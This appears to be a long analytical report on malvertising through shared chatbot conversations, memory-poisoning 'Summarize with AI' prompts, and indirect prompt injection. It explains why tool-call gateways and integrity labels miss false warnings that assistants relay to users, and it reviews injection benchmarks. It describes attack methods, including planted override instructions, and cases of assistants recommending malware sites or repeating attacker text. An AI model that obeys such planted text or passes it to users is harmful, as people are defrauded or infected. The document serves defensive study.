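The two companies used different names for the same trick, which complicates counting cases. Kaspersky calls the campaign it reported a variation of ClickFix. Huntress wrote that its December case was not ClickFix, apparently because the victim saw no fake test to prove they were human. But Huntress used the term for a similar infection it investigated in 2026.

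That later victim had searched for how to install Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on a Mac. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* reports that the person clicked a sponsored result and landed on a shared conversation on Claude's real website. The attacker had used the display name "Apple Support", which made the guide look like a joint effort by Apple and Anthropic. The pasted command started a six-step attack that led to MacSync, another program that steals data. This is the second infection in which an investigator traced a real person's path from a search to a shared conversation.

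Figures for the number of people affected are much less reliable. Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026) cites Moonlock Lab, a research group, for more than 15,600 "exposed users" in February 2026. The attackers had taken over Google advertising accounts and used them to promote public pages made with Claude, among other lures. The count does not separate people who only opened such a page from those who then ran the command and infected their computers.

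The security company Trend Micro goes further and refers to "confirmed victims". *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* reports that attackers directed more than 2,000 people to malicious pages between 8 April and 14 June 2026. The campaign's six waves add up to 2,530 traffic hits, and Taiwan's 30.5% share of the victims is its 772 hits divided by that total. A "victim" here is therefore a recorded visit, and the number of infections could be far lower.

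The attackers first used fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free hosting service. In May they moved to shared conversations on Claude's website. The last column of the table shows Trend Micro's hits divided by the length of each wave.

| Wave (2026) | Where the pages were | Traffic hits | Hits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 April | GitLab Pages | 753 | 126 |
| 14–21 April | GitLab Pages | 246 | 31 |
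| 22–28 April | GitLab Pages | 652 | 93 |
| 29 April–5 May | GitLab Pages | 248 | 35 |
| 6–14 May | Claude's website, except for 5 hits | 294 | 33 |
| 21 May–14 June | Claude's website | 337 | 13 |

Trend Micro calls the move to Claude's website a significant escalation because neither a browser nor a careful reader would find anything wrong with the address. This reasoning is sound, but daily traffic fell after the move. The attackers may have spent less on advertisements, or a larger share of visitors may have run the command because the page was on a trusted site, making the move worthwhile despite fewer visits. Neither explanation can be confirmed without a count of infections. After Trend Micro reported the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the conversations, and was working on further measures to limit abuse of the sharing feature.

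Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* describes a false outage notice that other attackers put on ChatGPT's own domain. They built it with ChatGPT's feature for displaying the result of code, so it looked like a complete web page and not like a chat. The notice told visitors that traffic was too high and that they should download the desktop version. The download site showed harmless content to automated scanners and the fake product to people. Push Security, which protects companies' browsers, found both the notice and the false Claude guides in its customers' systems, so the pages were reaching real users. Push had not established what the download did.

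According to The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware*, Push Security has named the technique "LLMShare" and says that four in five ClickFix attacks now reach people through search results instead of email. If that holds beyond Push's own customers, an organisation that checks only its incoming mail will miss most of these attacks.

In the newest case, the victim opens a chatbot that the attacker has set up. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Huntress found a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users can configure and publish, named "Plus 5.6". It passed for an official OpenAI model and sent users to a fake security check, which told them to run a Windows command. The malware could then access their files, screen, webcam and microphone. The attacker didn't need to sneak instructions past the model, because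 a custom GPT's builder writes the standing instructions that the model is supposed to follow.

Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, a review of such cases, reports that incidents tied to one redirect address continued through August 2026. Attackers evidently find the method worth repeating, regardless of how many people each new page fools.

### Software recommendations

An assistant can also send a person to malware by recommending a download. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that used other people's graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. The operators ran fake download sites for free utilities such as HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo, which enthusiasts with powerful graphics cards like to install. Microsoft had identified more than 150 malicious domains since March.

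The download contained the real program and a malicious file, which the program loaded when the user started it. That file quietly installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-control tool, which the attackers used to deliver the mining software. The miner stopped whenever the owner played a game or otherwise used the graphics card, which made it harder to notice. The remote access was the greater danger, because the attackers could have used it later for theft or ransomware.

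Microsoft examined these attacks directly, but it has less evidence that chatbots sent people to the malicious sites. Most of its account concerns people who clicked manipulated search results. In April, Microsoft saw reports that users "may have been directed" to the sites by chatbots. It then checked the domains on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and addresses, and found traffic data that pointed to chatbots as a possible source. Its account also includes one chatbot answer that contained links to the malicious domains.

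The example shows that at least one assistant recommended the sites. The traffic data suggest that somebody followed such a link, but this could have been a customer or a researcher checking the answer. Microsoft does not name anyone whose infection began with a chatbot or establish how the links got into the answers. Its opening summary nevertheless presents chatbot delivery as an observed part of the campaign, with more certainty than its own analysts had.

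Huntress reported a similar attack involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to VPN Central's *Bing AI pointed users to fake OpenClaw GitHub repos*, AI answers in Microsoft's Bing search led users to fake copies of the project on GitHub, where programmers publish code. The copies installed malware that steals data. Huntress thought that hosting the malware on GitHub had been enough to get it recommended. If so, the attackers did not need 150 domains or a network of planted reviews. GitHub responded quickly to Huntress's reports, but an assistant can recommend a new fake copy before GitHub removes it.

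Recommendations of this kind are more like the false telephone number than the shared conversation, because the user's own assistant gives the answer. A gateway around that assistant would therefore have a chance to inspect the link.

### Planted instructions

In the cases so far, nobody hid an order in material that the victim's assistant was reading. But real organisations do plant instructions for assistants, and Microsoft documented one form of this in February 2026. Some websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI" that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

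Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts among links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in fields that included finance, health and law. All were real businesses, not fraudsters, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add the buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

Microsoft saw the prompts directly but mostly did not see their effects. In an illustration with an invented website, the assistant stored the site as a trusted source. Microsoft says that success varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported. The harms it describes, a finance chief who signs a contract on biased advice and a parent who isn't told about the risks in an online game, are hypothetical. It gives no example of a real person who made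 a bad decision because of a planted memory.

The buttons also differ from indirect prompt injection because clicking one puts the company's text into the user's own message, which the model is supposed to follow. A model trained to ignore every instruction in a document would still follow this text, even though the user clicked on an offer of a summary.

A criminal could easily copy this method. The prompt might name a fake support site as the authority on an airline's phone numbers, and the victim might not ask about that airline until weeks later. Microsoft mentions a milder version of this risk. Many of the 31 companies' websites carry comments and forums, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' posts there as reliable too. One of the prompts promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known one, though Microsoft does not accuse its owner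 of fraud.

There appears to be no public case of a person acting on a false warning produced by the attack in the Gemini demonstrations. None of the infections and losses described above began with an injected summary.

One possible reason is that criminals have easier methods. False numbers and shared conversations don't depend on a model following a hidden instruction, which a vendor may block even if it worked the day before.

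The other possible reason is that nobody would notice. If the bookkeeper pays a false account because of an altered summary, the email looks harmless, the bank's records show an ordinary payment, and the summary may no longer exist when the real supplier asks for the money. The victim would probably report invoice fraud and never mention the assistant. Security companies are badly placed to notice such cases because they look for intrusions into computers. Sophos reviewed cases from its service for monitoring customers' systems, covering the year to the end of June 2026. Its analysts had tagged 86 of them for AI involvement, and 34 turned out to be genuine hostile uses of AI. Sophos added four more from other investigations, including a remote-control program that criminals had built with an AI coding agent and a fake Claude website that delivered a backdoor. Such a service can find the Mac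 owner who pasted a command, but a telephone call or a bank transfer leaves nothing on the computer for it to detect.

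## Why does a gateway that checks every tool call miss this?

A gateway misses these attacks because its rules cover the assistant's tool calls, while the harm comes from what the user does after reading the reply. Even if the gateway judges every tool call correctly, it has no control over the reply's text. The security principles behind such gateways are about fifty years old, and they help explain why stricter rules for tool calls would not stop these attacks.

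### What a reference monitor guarantees

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those people might write hostile programs, and recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy. One can write the policy as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, a device or another program), and the permitted kinds of access in each cell. Anderson set three requirements:

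- The monitor must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can change it can change its decisions.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson tested a commercial Honeywell system against this list. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that restriction switched off, even when acting for a user. The operating system and its supporting software also contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

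Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation. The system must check authority for every access to every object, with no way around the check. Saltzer and Schroeder added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

A gateway at the tool boundary can meet all three requirements. It runs as a separate program that the model cannot alter. Ordinary software carries out the tool calls, so a developer can send every one through the gateway first. The gateway's rules can be short and deterministic, without a language model. Narisetty and colleagues describe every credible defence of this kind as a reference monitor and use Anderson's requirements as a checklist. For example, a defence that lets a language model write the policy is harder to verify.

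Complete mediation of tool calls means that the gateway checks every access its policy table includes. That table might have columns for the mailbox, the payment service and the web, but it has none for the user's telephone. To protect the user from harm, the gateway would have to check every channel through which the assistant can have an effect. Even a flawless gateway doesn't do this, because one of those channels is the user, who can read the reply and act on it.

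Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access unless a rule permits it, so that any case the rules overlook is refused. A gateway can follow this principle by allowing only the tools on a list. Assistants normally do the opposite with replies, showing the text to the user unless something blocks it.

### A log with nothing to block

Suppose a user receives an email like the one in the Gemini demonstration, with a hidden instruction to add a false security warning to any summary. The user's assistant sits behind a gateway that lets it read the user's mailbox, requires approval for outgoing mail and blocks payments. The times and entries below are invented.

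| Time | Event | Gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The user asks for a summary of the newest email | Request from signed-in user |
| 09:14:03 | The assistant calls the email tool to read one message | Read, own mailbox: allowed |
| 09:14:06 | The assistant replies with an accurate summary, a false warning about a stolen password and a number to call | Task finished, no further tool calls |
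| 09:17:40 | The user dials the number | No entry |

The log contains a single action, reading the email, which the user had asked for and the policy allowed. The gateway was right to allow it and would be right to allow it again. Removing the assistant's other tools would not have changed the log, because the assistant didn't use them. The only tool rule that would have stopped the attack is one that forbids reading the email, which would also have prevented the assistant from summarizing it.

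The gateway could store the text of each reply, which would let an investigator search for the telephone number and warn other users. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a similar mechanism, which reliably records a breach instead of preventing it, and note that few computer systems rely on it because discovery is hard to guarantee. The log would contain the false warning but wouldn't mark it as false, so someone would first have to suspect it.

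A developer could also let the assistant show text only by calling a function that the gateway checks. This puts the reply into A, so the gateway mediates everything the assistant produces, but it still needs a rule for deciding which replies to allow. It can check a payment by comparing the account number with a list of known suppliers, whereas a paragraph of advice has no field for whether it is true. The gateway may, however, have a record of where the material for the paragraph came from, and security researchers have long used that kind of information.

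### Integrity labels on a reply

An integrity label marks data as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source. The best-known rules for using such labels come from K. J. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977). The report distinguishes direct threats, such as an attacker with a knife, from indirect threats, such as an attacker who poisons the food. A rule about who may touch the victim stops only the attacker with the knife.

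Biba gives each subject s and each object o an integrity level, written il(s) and il(o). Two levels are enough here, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. His strict integrity policy has two main rules:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), so a trusted program may not read untrusted data.
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), so an untrusted program may not change trusted data.

A second policy, the low-water mark, lets s read any object o but then sets the level of s to min(il(s), il(o)). The rule on modification then applies at that new level.

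Under the low-water mark, an assistant that starts at level 1 and reads an outsider's email drops to level 0, and whatever it writes next is also at level 0. MITRE's report proves that if information can travel from one object to another through any chain of programs and files, the last object's level cannot be higher than the first's. Rewriting the assistant's summary with a second model or storing it in a database therefore does not make it more trustworthy.

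This labelling works well for tool calls. In Narisetty and colleagues' version, an assistant that has read untrusted data may not authorise a high-integrity action, so a planted instruction to pay a stranger fails. The user loses little, because summarising an email does not require a payment. But the assistant has to reply to give the user any summary, and an accurate summary gets the same label as one that ends with a false warning.

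Applying the rules to the reply requires treating the user as a subject too, at level 1 because the user can make payments. This goes beyond Biba's model, in which the subjects are programs that run on people's behalf. The table shows how each of his policies would then treat the summary. The ring policy restricts only modification and leaves each subject to validate what it reads. The labelling policy updates the labels without restricting anything.

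| Policy | Effect on the user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | May not read the summary | Blocks the attack and every other summary of untrusted email |
| Low-water mark | May read it, but may then change nothing trusted | Stops the attack only if something can enforce the restriction on a person |
| Ring | May read it and has to judge it | Delivers both the summary and the attack |
| Labelling | May read it, marked as untrusted | Delivers both, with a notice |

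The report acknowledges that strict integrity makes many objects unreadable. For an assistant whose job is to read what outsiders write, those would include most of what it needs to read. The report also criticizes the low-water mark policy because a program that has dropped to a low level can recover only by restarting. A person who has read a false warning can't restart, and the gateway can't stop them from acting on it by phone.

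Most assistants today in effect follow the ring policy. Adding labels would be an improvement, since the user would at least learn that the text came from outside. But a label on every email summary would not help the user pick out the summary that contains a false warning.

With more levels, a company could give emails from verified suppliers a higher level than emails from strangers and include only the suppliers' emails in summaries. This would stop some attacks, but the summaries would leave out emails from new customers. It would also fail if an attacker broke into a supplier's mailbox, because the attacker's emails would then have the supplier's level.

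Labels also cannot catch a falsehood the model invents. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, points out that secrecy and integrity differ because a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce bad information without reading any. If Meta AI made up its confirmation of Dave Gaudreau's false Facebook number, a label based on the sources it had read would have marked the answer as trusted, because the model's only input was the user's question.

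### Why the user can't vouch for the reply

Systems with integrity labels need some way to raise a label, or they could never use untrusted data. The usual way is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat data from an untrusted source as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, if the user asks the assistant to read an email and add any meeting in it to the calendar, untrusted text has to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues report that two of the defences they compare, RTBAS and CaMeL, handle such cases by asking the user to approve. They warn that an attacker can target the user's judgement and that people tire of approving things.

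Endorsement works even less well for a reply. If the gateway prompts the user before showing the summary, the user has nothing to judge. If it prompts them afterwards, they have already read the warning and will endorse it if they believe it. Endorsement would add protection only if the user knew something relevant that did not come from the reply. For example, the bookkeeper might remember a letter from the supplier about its new bank, or call the supplier on a number from an old contract.

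Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys, held by different people or programs, is stronger than a lock with one, because no single deception is enough to open it. When the same person reads the summary and endorses it, deceiving that person is enough to turn both keys. Adding a second employee who reads only the same summary would not help much, because whoever holds the second key needs independent information.

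The user can even raise the label on the attacker's text by accident. Suppose the false summary tells the bookkeeper to type a certain sentence to the assistant to "update the supplier record". When the bookkeeper types it, the system labels it as trusted because it comes from the user, and the assistant may use its tools to carry it out. Biba's proof does not rule this out, because the information left the system through the screen and came back through the keyboard. Narisetty and colleagues note that labelling schemes generally treat the user's input as trustworthy, and consider the assignment of initial labels under-specified in every system they surveyed. In this case a tool call does follow, so the gateway can inspect the new account number, but it can't rely on the label.

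### Separating the models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. The controller between them is ordinary software that stores any untrusted text and gives the privileged model only a variable name for it.

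Willison works through a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email, which the controller stores as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.
4. The controller puts the summary on the screen.

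The privileged model never receives any of the email's text, so a planted order to delete the user's messages can't reach it. But the user reads VAR2 in full. If the email made the quarantined model add a false warning, the user sees that warning without any component breaking its rules. The controller displays the text as a separate step, so the attack gets through even though the reply is mediated.

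Willison warned at the time, under the heading "You're still vulnerable to social engineering", that the design assumes the user's own input is safe and fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in untrusted text. He also described an attack in the other direction, in which a planted instruction makes the assistant encode private data as a string of characters and tell the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. Blocking links and images would not stop this, because the user pastes the data into the website themselves. He called his own solution "pretty bad", partly for this reason.

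Later designs kept both the separation and the gap. Willison has written that his pattern influenced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design. CaMeL adds tags that record where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks them when the value reaches a tool. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for tool-using agents, while under attack. An undefended agent completed 84%. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but its designers explicitly list defending against attacks whose payload is text as a non-goal.

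Narisetty and colleagues find the same gap in every defence that only controls actions, and count misleading summaries among the harms that get through. They expect this undefended channel to grow as agents write more text that people act on. They have no measurements to support that forecast, but the gap itself follows from how the defences are designed. They also classify a chatbot that says something harmful as a content failure and an agent that does something harmful as an authorisation failure. That division helps engineers decide which component to fix, but it matters less to the bookkeeper, who loses the same money whether the assistant makes the payment or persuades a person to make it.

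### What an attack success rate leaves out

Narisetty and colleagues also tested one of these defences, Progent, an open-source gateway that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and updates them during the task. The researchers ran Progent on three AgentDojo applications with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and repeated the test three times. The figures are the average shares of attacks that succeeded.

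| Application | No defence | Progent | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced successful attacks, those in which the agent carried out the planted goal, to about a sixth. But under the standard attack, the share of user tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They also caution that they tested one defence with a weak model and one family of adapted attacks.

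The result is encouraging for tool calls, but it doesn't measure whether the agent relays planted instructions to the user. If the planted goal is to send money, and the agent refuses to make the payment but tells the user to make it by hand, the attack counts as failed even if the user then sends the money.

Suppose, for illustration, that a test has 100 attacks on tools, which succeed at the rates measured for Progent (25.8% without a defence and 4.2% with Progent), and 100 attacks that try to add a false warning to the reply. Suppose also that the assistant relays 40% of the warnings, with or without the gateway. Progent then reduces the number of successful attacks from 65.8 out of 200 (32.9%) to 44.2 (22.1%). That is a reduction of about a third, compared with five-sixths for attacks on tools alone. An attacker who knows that the gateway is there has good reason to use only false warnings,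 and the gateway would then stop none of the attacks.

The zeros for Workspace also need careful interpretation. Narisetty and colleagues examined a task where the user asked how many appointments they had on 15 May. One calendar entry contained a planted instruction to forward a security code to an outside address and delete the email containing the code. The agent read the entry, ignored the instruction and listed three appointments. The researchers conclude that small agents tend to resist injection on tasks that only involve reading, because the model keeps answering the question instead of switching to a new series of actions.

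That explanation gives little reason to expect relayed instructions to fail, because they are part of an answer. An order to add one sentence to the list of appointments would not have required the agent to stop answering, so it might have worked where the order to send email failed, though the experiment didn't include such a case. Model makers also train their models to ignore planted instructions of every kind, but attackers who adapt to such training have often got past it.

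Narisetty and colleagues leave for their next study the question of whether an attack can succeed while staying entirely within the actions that the agent is authorised to take. The log example shows that it can, if success includes harm that a person carries out, because that attack needed only one authorised read and a reply.

### When the user approves a tool call

A user can also cause harm by approving an action that the assistant has described falsely. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can make payments, but only after the bookkeeper clicks "Approve". A planted instruction makes the assistant prepare a payment to the attacker's account and describe it as the supplier's regular monthly bill. The bookkeeper approves it, and the assistant sends the money to the attacker.

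The payment, unlike the telephone call, is a tool call, so the gateway receives the real account number and amount before the money moves. It can put those values in the approval request instead of the assistant's description, and it can refuse a payment to an unknown account even if the bookkeeper approves it. If the attack succeeds, the gateway had enough information to stop it but didn't use it well.

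An accurate approval request does not always protect the user. The gateway might correctly display a payment of $4,200 to a new account, but if the bookkeeper has already read a summary that falsely says the supplier changed banks, they will expect a new account. A rule about new accounts still works here because it doesn't depend on what the bookkeeper believes.

Approval is a weaker safeguard when an assistant asks for it often. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, since people use an assistant to avoid tedious work, and he expected approval prompts to fail badly as a security measure. He had no data on users, but the concern is reasonable for any assistant that asks about every small action.

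The adapted attack on Progent used a false description to deceive a model instead of a person. The planted text presented the harmful action as harmless, already authorised and necessary, to get the model that updates Progent's rules to permit it. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording made the agent less likely to follow the planted instruction, so the low rate may not mean that the model updating the rules was hard to fool. The rate also doesn't measure how often a tired user would approve the action.

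### Is this ordinary phishing?

One can argue that none of this is the gateway's concern. People receive fraudulent messages by post, telephone and email, and decide for themselves whether to believe them. A mail program that displays a fraudulent email has not failed at access control. An assistant's user is also free to ignore the warning or ring the company on a number from its website.

The founding texts give this view some support. Saltzer and Schroeder use "protection" narrowly, for controls on how running programs access stored information. Anderson says that the reference monitor does not cover protecting communications between users and the system. A narrow scope also makes engineering sense, because a component that had to judge whether advice was true would need to understand language and know about the world, and it could hardly be small enough to verify. Adding that job to the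 gateway could weaken the guarantee it now gives for tool calls.

These are good reasons to keep the judgement of text out of the reference monitor, but the system as a whole is still responsible for it. Anderson lists communications between users and the system among the things the monitor depends on, and says other measures must secure them. He was probably thinking of wiretaps, not persuasion, but the same reasoning applies. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole". A company makes that mistake if it reads "no successful injections" as a promise that its employees' bank transfers are safe.

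The comparison with a mail program also overlooks that a mail program shows the sender's words under the sender's name. In the Gemini and Bing Chat demonstrations, the assistant presented the attacker's message as its own, so the user couldn't see who sent it, which is the most useful fact for judging it. Saltzer and Schroeder's demand that a system identify the source of every request applies to programs, but a person deciding whether to pay needs the same information.

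A few words can show where a claim came from. "The sender says the supplier has a new bank account" leaves the bookkeeper as free to doubt the claim as the email itself would, while "the supplier has a new bank account" leaves less room for doubt. The user still decides to pay, and a court might well put some of the blame on them. But the product's maker can change how the product presents such claims, for instance by restricting the form of the reply.

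## How often do models repeat planted instructions to the user?

Published success rates for planted instructions range from below 1% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from what each test counts and how many tries the attacker gets. Many of the newest tests count only harmful actions, which a gateway can inspect, so they are of little use for estimating P(relay | read), the chance that an assistant that reads planted text will repeat it to the user. Tests that score the model's text suggest that this chance is substantial for undefended models. Training can bring it close to zero for known attacks, but attacks designed to defeat that training have raised it again.

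### From a planted sentence to a percentage

A test needs a task from the user, a document with a planted instruction, and a check on whether the reply does what the planted text asked. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give the formal version. An application sends its model f an instruction sᵗ followed by data xᵗ, and the user receives the reply f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where ⊕ joins two texts. The attacker has a separate task, with instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ, and can change only the application's data. An attack A produces the compromised data

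x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

and succeeds if f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) accomplishes the attacker's task instead of the user's. The simplest attack adds the attacker's text to the end of the document, so x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ. A stronger one first inserts a fake answer to the user's request and an order to ignore earlier instructions.

The bookkeeper's email would make a test item like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| User's instruction sᵗ | Summarise this email |
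| User's data xᵗ | A supplier's email about an unpaid bill |
| Attacker's instruction sᵉ | End the summary with the following notice |
| Attacker's data xᵉ | A notice that the supplier has a new account, with its number |
| Check | Does the reply tell the user to use the new account? |

The success rate is the average score over many such items:

ASV = (1/n) Σ M(f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), yᵉ)

ASV stands for attack success value, n is the number of items, yᵉ is the answer the attacker wants, and M is 1 if the reply matches it and 0 otherwise. If 40 of 100 summaries pass on the false account, the rate is 40%.

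When the user's task was a summary, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored an average of 0.75 on seven attacker tasks. This score understates how often GPT-4 did what the attacker asked, because it did some of the tasks badly. They therefore also measured how often its replies matched those it gave when asked to do the attacker's task directly, and this matching rate was 0.88. The matching rate is the better guide to how often a model would repeat a planted warning, since copying one takes no skill.

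The definition doesn't fully fit relayed instructions because it requires the attacker's task to replace the user's. The Gemini email instead produced a normal summary with a warning at the end. A benchmark for this subject should also count replies that complete both tasks.

A search for the account number would also wrongly count a reply that protects the bookkeeper by quoting the notice and calling it suspicious. The scoring method can change the measured rate. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised, while fixed rules found 15.4%.

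A test also needs a baseline run with no planted instructions, because a model may give the attacker's preferred answer by chance. On one paper-reviewing task in *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests long documents, a model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time without an attack and 100% of the time under each of six attacks. The baseline would be practically zero for a made-up account number, but it could be much higher for a vague goal such as "recommend this product".

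### Tests that score the reply

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, the benchmark closest to this subject, which scores what models write. Its summarization test plants each of 75 instructions at the start, middle and end of 100 news articles, giving 22,500 prompts. Other parts ask questions about emails, web pages, tables and code. Each model replied once to each prompt, and a combination of rules, language detection and a model acting as judge determined whether the attack had worked.

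| User's task | GPT-4 | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | 39.2% | 19.7% |
| Answer a question about a web page | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Answer a question about an email | 15.2% | 7.3% |

Planted instructions worked more often in summaries than in answers to questions about text, and Yi and colleagues suspect the layout of the prompt was the cause. The document came last in the summary task, while the user's question came after it in the question tasks. Planted instructions also worked best at the end of a document, where the Gemini demonstration put its hidden sentence.

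Planted instructions that fitted the user's task or had a specific malicious aim worked more often than instructions to do something unrelated. Yi and colleagues suggest that models accept the former more easily because such instructions need not conflict with the original task. The same would apply to a false warning added to a summary.

In BIPIA's opening example, GPT-4 answers a user's question by recommending a fake antivirus program. But the researchers reviewed the benchmark's attacks by hand and removed any that could harm property or health, which presumably rules out instructions to pay a false account. The results therefore show how often models passed on milder text. Models might refuse blatant scams more often, but a scam written as a routine notice would contain little to trigger a refusal.

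Two 2026 tests also score text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) plants instructions in social web pages that an assistant retrieves to answer questions. When the instruction was in an image's alternative text, the description provided for people who cannot see the image, the model followed it in 4.8% to 27.8% of queries, depending on the set-up.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) had models use supplied documents to produce industrial paperwork, including customs classifications, hazard classifications and procurement records. The attack succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials with a planted instruction (65.1%). Attempts to falsify the output worked best in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. Attempts to break the document's format or extract data succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials.

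Falsified paperwork resembles the bookkeeper's case because a person or company may rely on it even if the assistant makes no tool call. But models might repeat a false security warning less often than they falsify paperwork. Paperwork has a fixed form, so a false value fits into an expected field, while the warning has to appear in a summary where nobody asked for one.

### Tests that score actions

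Like the Progent test, other agent benchmarks count only what the agent does with its tools, not what it tells the user. In some test items from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and one email claims that the user has already authorised the assistant to act. The assistant passes if it sends no email, even if it tells the user to pay a stranger.

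*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and the attack was concealed from the user. But an instruction relayed to the user has to be visible to work, so the low rates don't show that these models would leave a false warning out of a summary.

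*INFUSE*, which evaluates an agent's whole run, found that GPT-5 often treated instructions planted in files and tool results as necessary steps of the user's task and carried them out alongside it. GPT-5 still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a finished task doesn't show that the agent ignored the planted instructions.

In 2023, Yi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that attacks succeeded more often as a model's general ability or size increased, with correlations of about 0.64, perhaps because better models were better at following instructions, including planted ones. In the 2026 competition, however, a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. This suggests that developers can improve resistance without making models less capable.

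### How many tries the attacker gets

All 13 models in the competition proved vulnerable even though only about 3% of attempts succeeded (8,648 successes), so a low success rate per attempt doesn't show that a model is safe. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2% of distinct submissions worked in two earlier public contests. They also found that attackers in one of those contests favoured techniques that common benchmarks test too little, so a benchmark's average may not reflect the attacks a determined attacker would send.

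Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an automated attacker adapted its text. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The reported rates are lower, which suggests that some targets kept resisting. Narisetty and colleagues write that the failure probability "climbs toward certainty under repetition", but 63% is too low to support that. The figures cover coding actions, so they don't show how often a summary would include false advice, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

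The table compares tests by what they scored and how many tries they allowed.

| Test | What it scored | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, GPT-4 summaries | Text | One reply per fixed prompt | 39.2% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Text in generated documents | 3,000 trials in all | 65.1% |
| *INFUSE* | An agent's whole run | The benchmark's own attacks | 19.6% |
| Public competition | Harmful, concealed actions | Over 271,000 in all | 0.5–8.5% per model |
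| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding actions | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |

A criminal who sends bulk email can subscribe to the assistant their victims use, try wordings on their own mailbox until one works, and then send that one to everybody. The rate that matters is then the best wording's success rate, which can be far above the average of all the attempts. Good wordings may also work on other assistants. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

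### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

The simplest defence is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore any instructions in the document. Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, and it worked poorly for summaries. Telling the model to keep to its instruction whatever malicious users might say cut the attack's success value from 0.74 to 0.13 when the user's task was to detect hateful text, but only from 0.75 to 0.73 when the task was to summarise. Repeating the user's request after the document lowered the value for summaries to 0.70.

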